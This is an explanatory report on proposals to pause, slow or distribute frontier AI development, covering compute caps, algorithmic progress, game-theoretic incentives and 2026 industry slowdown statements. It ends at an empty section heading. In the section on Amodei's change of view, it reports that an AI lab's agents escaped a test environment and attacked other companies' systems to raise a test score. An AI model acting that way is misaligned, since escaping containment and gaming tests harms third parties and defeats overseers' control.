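# Can Restricting AI Development Halt It, or Should Capable Models Be Widely Distributed?

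## What is being proposed and what would count as success

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of data. They can write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far. Some people want governments or companies to halt or slow the development of frontier models because they fear harms such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and the loss of human control over AI. Others think that nobody can stop this work, or that nobody should, and that developers should distribute capable models widely so that no small group controls them.

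A developer can support both restriction and distribution, by wanting slower progress on the most capable models and wide access to less capable ones. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed a call by the head of Anthropic, a rival developer, for a coordinated slowdown (Geo News, *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?*, 2026). OpenAI had also signed that summer's open letter in favour of models that anyone can download. Willison counted 235 companies as supporters of the letter in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

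### How developers build a frontier model

Building a frontier model takes chips, algorithms, data and people. Workers first collect text, images and other material from the internet, filter it and convert it into a form a program can learn from. In pre-training, the developer runs this material through a neural network, a large web of simple calculations. The strengths of the network's connections are numbers called weights or parameters, which the training algorithm adjusts whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Building a leading system from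 scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, an estimate that Inside Privacy relayed in *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. But operations are only half of the story, because methods improve. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

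effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

Suppose a new method achieves with 10^25 operations what used to take 10^26. A run of 10^26 operations with the new method is then equivalent to a run of 10^27 with the old one. This matters for a common kind of rule that applies only above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. The threshold limits how much compute developers can use before the rule applies, but it doesn't limit how efficiently they use it, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year.

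Chips are still the easiest input for a government to act on. They are physical, frontier developers need many of them, and the data centres that house them draw a lot of power. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a deal with China on how many gigawatts of new data centres each side may build. It argues that the next stage of the race needs massive additions of capacity, so even a coarse cap would delay it significantly. But developers can increasingly split training across several sites, and they can gain capability cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward, since it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it spreads existing capabilities.

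Data is harder to control. Copyright and privacy law can limit what developers collect, but in post-training they increasingly use synthetic data generated by software. Algorithms are harder still, because ideas are easy to copy. A government could ban certain research or its publication. If it limits only large computing clusters, someone could publish a method efficient enough to make the limit pointless.

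The remaining target is people, but AI systems now do part of the research that used to take human researchers. A rule aimed at hiring, or at what researchers agree to work on, would have less effect as developers approach recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable AI systems. Outsiders struggle to tell how close developers are to that point. When the nonprofit evaluator METR prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Anthropic has proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its compute.

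A rule can also apply to the finished model instead of the inputs, for instance by requiring tests before release or by capping capability. Such a rule requires a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested pretraining loss, a score of how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. This omission matters because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them.

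### From a permanent ban to a speed limit

In this debate, a halt means stopping all work that makes frontier models more capable. A moratorium is a halt imposed by a rule, and a pause is a halt intended to be temporary. A slowdown, or pacing, means deliberately making frontier models improve more slowly without stopping their improvement. People use these words loosely, which causes much of the disagreement. *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses "slowing down" to cover three different things: reducing the speed of AI progress in general, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, and halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

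*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, published by the Future of Life Institute, proposes a conditional moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories would lift the prohibition once there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably, and once the public strongly supports doing so. This is softer than a permanent ban, which would have no provision for lifting it, but the moratorium has no end date and would be permanent in practice if superintelligence turned out to be unsafe by nature. Grace makes the same allowance for her third category.

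*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) outlines a possible version of such a rule between states. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Although the proposal is strict, it targets future models and would let people keep using today's safe applications.

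A pause stops development for a fixed period. The standard example is the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing frontier models. Its signers included Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, as Gizmodo recalled in *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. Speed limits are at the mild end of the proposals. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a kind of hybrid, in which a developer may pass each of a series of capability thresholds only after showing adequate safeguards. This would work as a speed limit if the safeguards came quickly and as a moratorium if they did not. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI's leaders did not specify where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

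Two side effects, overhangs and covert projects, can undo any of these. An overhang is a stock of chips or methods that builds up unused during a restriction and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the restriction ends. A covert project is secret AI development that breaks an agreed limit.

### From closed service to open weights

Distribution comes in degrees too. In increasing order of access, a developer can keep a model wholly to itself, let people use it through an app, let other companies build it into their own software, or let customers partly retrain it for their own purposes on the developer's machines. These are all closed models, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the developer's service, and the developer can monitor or end their access.

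An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call such models "open source", but the developer usually withholds the training code and data, and sometimes attaches a restrictive licence, as Meta did with its Llama models. Unlike every earlier step, the step from closed to open-weight is irreversible, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's computers. Users can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model.

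Staged access lies between the two. The developer gives a model first to selected users, such as people who secure software, and later to others. The last stage may be a closed service available to the general public or an open release, so "staged" specifies the order in which people get a model but not how widely it is finally distributed.

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at less than a year, while the more recent essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts it at about six months. The lag affects a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Small increases in risk can still add up over many releases.

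Spreading the use of AI and spreading the ability to advance it are separate aims, and a plan may serve one without the other. Someone who downloads a frontier model's weights can use and adapt the model, but doesn't get the chips and staff needed to build the next one. *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes this point about OpenAI's original plan, from the 2010s, to be open. Critics at the time assumed that a leaked algorithm would make anyone a frontier developer, which is more alarming than people being able to run a model but not improve on it.

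### Four meanings of success

"Can AI development be halted?" is at least four questions, and people often mistake a confident answer to one for an answer to all of them.

Someone may mean stopped for good. This is the most demanding standard, since a single successful covert project at any later date defeats it.

A halt may also mean stopping until a condition is met. In that case, the rule succeeds if it holds until then, however long that takes. It can fail by collapsing early or because people can't agree whether the condition has been met. If the condition is "broad scientific consensus", for example, someone has to decide which scientists count and how much agreement is enough.

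A third meaning is that development is slowed by months or years. The delay is the date a capability arrives under the restriction minus the date it would have arrived otherwise. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends under the name Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, a delay of ten years. Only one of the two dates can be observed, so any estimate of the delay depends on a forecast. The delay can also differ from the length of the restriction. If developers pause for six months and the overhang then lets them recover four of those months, the delay is two months.

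Last, success may mean keeping a capability from some people, in which case the goal must specify whom and for how long. If closed models stay six months ahead of open ones, criminals who depend on open weights get each capability six months later. That delay may give defenders enough time to find and repair the flaws that the capability exposes. Theft of the closed models' weights would end the delay at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

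The table judges five proposals by these standards on the generous assumption that everyone covered obeys.

| Proposal | Stopped for good? | Stopped until a condition is met? | Slowed? | Kept out of some hands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | No | No, it ends by date | Yes, by six months minus any catch-up | No |
| Conditional prohibition of superintelligence | Only if the conditions are never met | Yes | Yes, for an unknown time | No, it binds everyone alike |
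| Plan A | No | No, it aims at a slower pace | Yes, by ten years in the scenario | No, it spreads capability |
| Cap on new data-centre power | No | No | Yes, until better methods make up for the missing chips | No |
| Staged access to a new model | No | No | No | Yes, until the wider release |

Every row of the table has at least one "no", so an opponent can always truthfully say that a proposal will fail. Grace criticizes one form of this argument, which treats a delay that cannot last forever as though it gained no time at all. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and present a delay as a solution. Plan A avoids both mistakes. As Axios reported in *First look* (2026), the view behind it is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready.

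### The main positions

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence want no one to build it until it is demonstrably safe and the public agrees. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed version of this proposal considered here.

Supporters of a coordinated slowdown think competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the work of preventing harm needs time to catch up with capabilities. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies made a more limited request, asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder stressed in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the employees were not calling for a stop or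 a pause.

A third group would keep building AI under regulation that requires tests before release and lets the government block dangerous models. Amodei took this position three months earlier, in an essay that Axios covered in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeats his reasoning that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

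Supporters of wide distribution answer that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find flaws only in models they can examine. They also argue that people own a model on their own computer in a way they never own a company's service.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, which combines slowing AI development with distributing it. The United States and China would prohibit rapid, AI-driven leaps in capability, publish the research done in frontier training centres, and let several companies in several countries reach comparable levels. If the deal broke down, computing capacity added under it would be destroyed. "Distribution" here means many developers and public methods, not the release of every model's weights.

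Some politicians want none of this, and fear that regulation would stifle innovation and hand the race to China.

Anyone weighing a proposal to restrict AI can start with how long it would delay development if everyone obeyed, because a rule that would barely delay it even then needs no further study. The next step is to consider whether companies would hold back voluntarily, whether public opposition could force them to, and what happened with earlier technologies that governments banned or delayed. Enforcement follows, first through national law and chip export controls, then through an international agreement that rivals would have to verify and keep. If the proposal passes these tests, its drawbacks still have to be weighed, including the chance that a pause does more harm than good. The case for distribution can be examined in the same way, starting with the benefits of wide access,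 then the risk that an open release adds, and finally the choice between releasing a model openly, releasing it later and restricting who may use it.

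## Calculating how much time a limit on computing power buys

A cap on computing power limits one factor in effective compute but lets the other, algorithmic efficiency, keep growing, so it delays a capability but doesn't rule it out. How long the delay lasts depends on how fast each factor grows.

### The formula

Suppose training compute grows by a factor c every year, and algorithmic progress multiplies the value of each operation by a factor a every year. After t years, effective compute is (c × a)^t times today's level. Setting this equal to a target of M times today's level and taking natural logarithms (written ln) gives:

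time without a cap = ln M / (ln c + ln a)

If a rule freezes training compute at today's level, c equals 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. That leaves:

time with compute frozen = ln M / ln a

The delay is the second time minus the first.

A recent value for c is 4.3, which the statistics website Our World in Data published in December 2026 from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. For a, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a central estimate of 6. A thousandfold increase in effective compute then takes 6.91 / (1.46 + 1.79), or about 2.1 years, without a cap. With compute frozen it takes 6.91 / 1.79, or about 3.9 years. The freeze delays the target by about 21 months. Other assumptions give quite different answers for the same target:

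| Assumption | c | a | Time without a cap | Time with compute frozen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimates | 4.3 | 6 | 2.1 years | 3.9 years | 21 months |
| Compute would have grown more slowly anyway | 2 | 6 | 2.8 years | 3.9 years | 13 months |
| Algorithmic progress is twice as fast | 4.3 | 36 | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 7 months |
| The rule also limits research | 4.3 | 6, cut to 2 by the rule | 2.1 years | 10 years | 7.8 years |

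"Twice as fast" means that developers gain in six months what used to take them a year, so a yearly gain of a factor of 6 becomes a factor of 6 × 6 = 36.

The freeze lengthens the wait by the same proportion for every target, because M cancels out of the ratio of the two times. With current estimates, the wait grows by 81%. The freeze delays a tenfold target by seven months, and each further factor of ten adds another seven. It therefore delays capabilities that are nearly here only a little, and distant ones longer.

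These figures assume that the cap starts at today's level, but many proposals set it higher to spare existing products. If the cap allows ten times today's training compute, developers need about 19 months to reach it. By then they are most of the way to the thousandfold target, so the cap delays them by about five months instead of 21.

### How firm the growth rates are

The figure of 4.3 describes the trend across notable models since 2010. About half of those models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations.

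The supply of chips suggests that c will fall. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sales growth has slowed recently. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold in *The Epoch Brief*. They add that any further slowing since 2024 is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

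If sales continue on this path, the total stock of chips will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too. Training runs can grow faster than the stock for a while, since a developer can put a larger share of its chips into one run or train for longer, but both have limits. With c at 2.5, the delay is about 16 months. The largest developers may sustain faster growth by outbidding everyone else. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also by Josh You, estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year.

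The estimate of a is much shakier. Ho and colleagues started from 1,324 scores that 179 AI models had obtained on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests. They placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. To separate compute from methods, they used the equation

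C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had built with the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. With k in hand, they could work out b for every model, and at the frontier it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Put differently, about 0.3 of the 0.55 units a year would have continued with training compute held fixed.

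In the same equation, a thousandfold increase in effective compute adds 0.168 × 6.91, or about 1.16 units, slightly more than the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

But k rests on only twelve Llama models, and the three generations give very different values for a: 5, 4 and 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range for a runs from 1 to 50. They estimate that capability would rise by between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year at fixed compute. For a target 1.16 units away, the low rate implies a delay of more than nine years and the high rate a delay of less than three months. The 21 months in the table are the centre of a very wide range, which is too uncertain for that number alone to justify a policy.

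### What has driven recent progress

Evidence from 2026 suggests faster algorithmic progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

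Comparing models with nearly the same pretraining shows how much the later stages add. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives several examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built with Ho's method. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 is about half a unit above GPT-4o, which is nearly a year of progress at the frontier. Developers would have needed about 20 times the training compute for the same gain from scaling alone.

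The reverse case is GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better pretraining loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all progress came from post-training and reasoning. But pretraining has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. A cap on large pretraining runs might therefore have slowed OpenAI little in 2024 and could slow it more now.

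To measure the pace of progress inside Anthropic, METR staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The estimate covers tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ.

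METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Suppose that Anthropic's earlier pace matched the values of c and a used above, and that its total pace has since doubled while compute contributed as much as before. Methods would then have to improve nearly three times as fast as before to account for the extra speed, and the delay from freezing training compute would fall to less than four months. If the total pace rose by a factor of only 1.4, the lower estimate, the delay would be about nine months.

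How long this pace will last depends on its cause. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems that help with research, though it thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI. He reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments, and that those chips account for part of the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the gain from reasoning training, arriving a year later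 than OpenAI's. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not double until late 2025, and that doubling looks much the same.

If nostalgebraist is right, methods are improving faster than they used to, but the pace will not necessarily increase again. If METR is right, the pace may well keep increasing as AI systems get better. If Tadepalli is right, a government can slow this improvement by restricting the chips that companies use for research. In all three cases, a cap that covers only training runs could result in just a short delay.

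### What the formula leaves out

The formula keeps *a* constant regardless of compute, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. How much a cap hinders them depends on what it covers. If it limits only the size of a single training run, a developer can use its spare chips for thousands of smaller experiments. A cap on the total stock of chips limits both training and research.

Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe how the two inputs to research combine:

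rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose a cap leaves developers with half the research compute they would otherwise have had. Algorithms then improve at 73% of their former pace, since 0.5^0.45 is 0.73. With training compute frozen, reaching the thousandfold target takes 5.3 years instead of 3.9, which lengthens the delay from 21 months to a little over three years. But doubling labour, which here includes the work of AI systems as well as people, would cancel the effect, and companies can now add labour by running more AI agents. Because those agents need chips, a cap on the total stock of chips would limit them, but a cap on training runs would not.

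Some methods also produce large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If developers find the design while runs are small and measure its benefit after runs have grown, they credit the design with a gain that depended on the extra compute. Much of that gain would not have appeared if compute had been frozen.

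This could make a cap more effective than the formula implies. Suppose a is 6 while compute grows but only 4 when it stands still. The wait with frozen compute is then five years, and the delay is almost three. Davidson expects the correction to be small for figures that AI companies calculate internally, because they probably measure progress every few months, so compute has little time to grow between measurements. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is more vulnerable to the error because it compares models from several years of growing compute, and the researchers lacked the data to test whether algorithmic progress depends on scale.

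Other omissions make a cap less effective. A finished model can compute for longer on each problem without a larger training run. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the time developers began to use more computing per answer and more reinforcement learning, but it could not separate the effects of these two changes, which came within months of each other. One of its measures, from a programming benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The gains may therefore depend on giving models enough attempts and tools, and on training them for the kind of task in question.

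The largest unknown is whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. In the simplest models, the answer depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to research. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the AI researchers productive enough to find the next one sooner. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the researchers' productivity, and progress fades. In Davidson's chart of the first case, progress explodes within five to eight months of the full automation of research, with no new hardware. In that case, a freeze on computing power that began after full automation would gain months at most. It would gain more time if it began while people were still doing most of the work.

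### Why compute thresholds go out of date

A compute threshold becomes less effective over time for the same reason a freeze does. If a is 6, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today requires about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. To keep the threshold covering the same capability, lawmakers have to divide it by six every year. At the faster rate of 36, they have to do so every six months.

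Anthropic has already trained models that fall below one such threshold, 10^26 FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said in December that this threshold misses some highly capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that because the rules relied on it, they did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

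If algorithms become six times more efficient each year (a = 6), cutting the compute threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress. At a = 36, it offsets less than eight months, so the new threshold would also need replacing soon. McCandlish also wants rules to take account of what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Such rules would stay useful for longer, but a regulator can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before they start it, so a regulator can at least use a compute threshold to trigger an inspection in advance.

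The disclosure is a bigger problem for agreements that rely on counting chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's figure includes post-training, so the company did not get below 10^26 by leaving out reinforcement learning. Plan A calls for publishing new training methods, on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If 10^26 operations are enough for a model near the frontier, smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough too. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers "most" Claude models, and the strongest ones may well have used more. That is a fair correction, but it will matter less as algorithms improve. At a = 6, developers could match GPT-6 Astra with fewer than 10^26 operations about 15 months from now.

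### Adding limits on research

Some proposals therefore try to slow algorithmic progress directly. If limits on research cut a from 6 to 2 while training compute continues to grow 4.3-fold a year, the thousandfold target arrives after 3.2 years instead of 2.1, a delay of 13 months. Freezing compute alone delays it by 21 months. Doing both delays it by almost eight years, far more than the 34-month sum of the separate delays, because either measure alone leaves the other source of progress growing at its full rate.

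This calculation is why the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts dangerous research as well as large training runs. Plan A calls for publishing research instead, so it depends even more on controlling the chips.

Nobody has measured how far a ban on certain research would reduce *a*, and the combined delay depends heavily on that number. If *a* fell only to 4, the delay would be just under three years. A ban would also have to cover the experiments that AI agents run inside companies, which produce no published papers.

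Tadepalli favours limiting the chips available for research, which are easier to count than ideas. But the limit would have to be severe: by Greenblatt's equation, lowering *a* from 6 to 2 this way would require cutting research compute to about an eighth of what developers would otherwise use, and preventing them from compensating with more labour.

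## Checking whether companies would slow down by themselves

A company that slows down gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides each make the choice that is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

### A game between two companies

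Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3, in arbitrary units. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it captures most of the market and gets 5, while the other gets 0. The table shows one company's payoffs.

| What the company does | Its rival slows | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | 3 | 0 |
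| Races, with no inspection | 5 | 1 |
| Races, with inspection and a penalty | 2 | −2 |

Without inspection, each company gets a higher payoff by racing, whether its rival slows down (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). So both companies race and get 1 each. Both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both slowed down, but a promise to slow down doesn't change the payoffs, so neither company has much reason to believe the other's promise.

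Now suppose that inspectors catch a racing company half the time, and that being caught carries a penalty of 6. This lowers the average payoff from racing by 3, which gives the last row of the table. Slowing down is then the better choice whatever the rival does, because the company gets 3 instead of 2 if the rival slows down, and 0 instead of −2 if the rival races.

For this to work, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty has to be more than 2. With a penalty of 6, inspectors must catch racing more than a third of the time. If they catch it only a quarter of the time, the average penalty is 1.5. A company that races against a slow rival then gets 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would get by slowing down too. But if its rival races, it gets −0.5 by racing, which is worse than the 0 it would get by slowing down. Weak enforcement can therefore lead one company to race while the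 other slows down and gets nothing.

### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that companies care only about beating each other, but many of the people who run them also fear a disaster that would hurt everyone. Suppose that any race, by one company or by both, adds an expected loss of 3 to each of them. If its rival slows down, a company then gets 2 by racing, which is less than it gets by slowing down too. If its rival races, it gets −2 by racing and −3 by slowing down, so racing is better. Each company now wants to do whatever the other does, so good evidence that the other is slowing down is enough to make it slow down too, without a penalty.

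Fear of disaster won't make companies slow down if each thinks it is the safest one. RogerDearnaley makes this argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If Anthropic thinks that things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds advanced AI first and a 60% chance when a rival does, then a 20% chance of disaster is terrifying, but by its own estimate stopping alone would raise that to 40%. Several companies can believe they are the safest at the same time.

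Companies also face this choice more than once. Suppose they play the same game every few months, and each threatens to race forever if the other ever does. A company that breaks the deal gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later one. Slowing down is worthwhile as long as the company gives each round at least half as much weight as the one before. That condition is less likely to hold as companies approach recursive self-improvement, because a company that expects a decisive lead has little reason to care about later rounds.

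Finally, caution can help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

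### From "untenable" to "we must"

Proposals for companies to pause together predate the current alarm. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities and cited a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. Companies did not take up the idea of a general slowdown until 2026.

In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped. But he also saw a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary, if there was better evidence of imminent and concrete danger.

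By September, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that in July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked other companies' systems to get a better score on a test. Amodei feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He added that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

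His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
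3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Amodei has changed his mind less than it may seem. He now supports a slower pace of AI development, but still regards stopping or pausing it as "infeasible and undesirable". He does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The only step Anthropic can take alone does not slow anything by itself, but it would make a later promise to slow down easier to check.

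### The staff statement and the legislators' reply

Many of his competitors' employees had already asked for something similar. "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, asks the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed it. A week later, Congressman Gottheimer (2026) said in *STATEMENT* that the number was above 1,300.

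Nolan reported that senior signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also lists OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reports that employees of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French developer Mistral signed too.

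The statement is good evidence that many people inside the companies see themselves as stuck in something like the two-company game, since it cites intense competitive pressure against slowing down alone. It is much weaker evidence that they will slow down. It commits no company to anything, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

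Some state legislators thought the companies should not wait for the federal government. On September 3, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The five signers had sponsored frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. They wanted the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and let third parties verify it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see the framework as a replacement for government action. They did not mention penalties, so the framework would work best if the companies really fear a disaster and each mainly needs to know that the others are slowing down.

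### Inspectors inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing so far to the inspectors in the game. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees had access as embedded evaluators. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes its agreements for four outside groups. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

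One company took a step alone, and its main rival took a similar one within about a month. This fits Amodei's theory that good practices spread, though he also credits the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with the developers, with advocating similar steps across the industry. The evaluators might well notice an undeclared training run. But METR, unlike bank supervisors, has no regulator behind it and can't fine a company or stop its work. The main penalty is a bad report, and the company can remove some of the details.

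### How much the voluntary delays slowed

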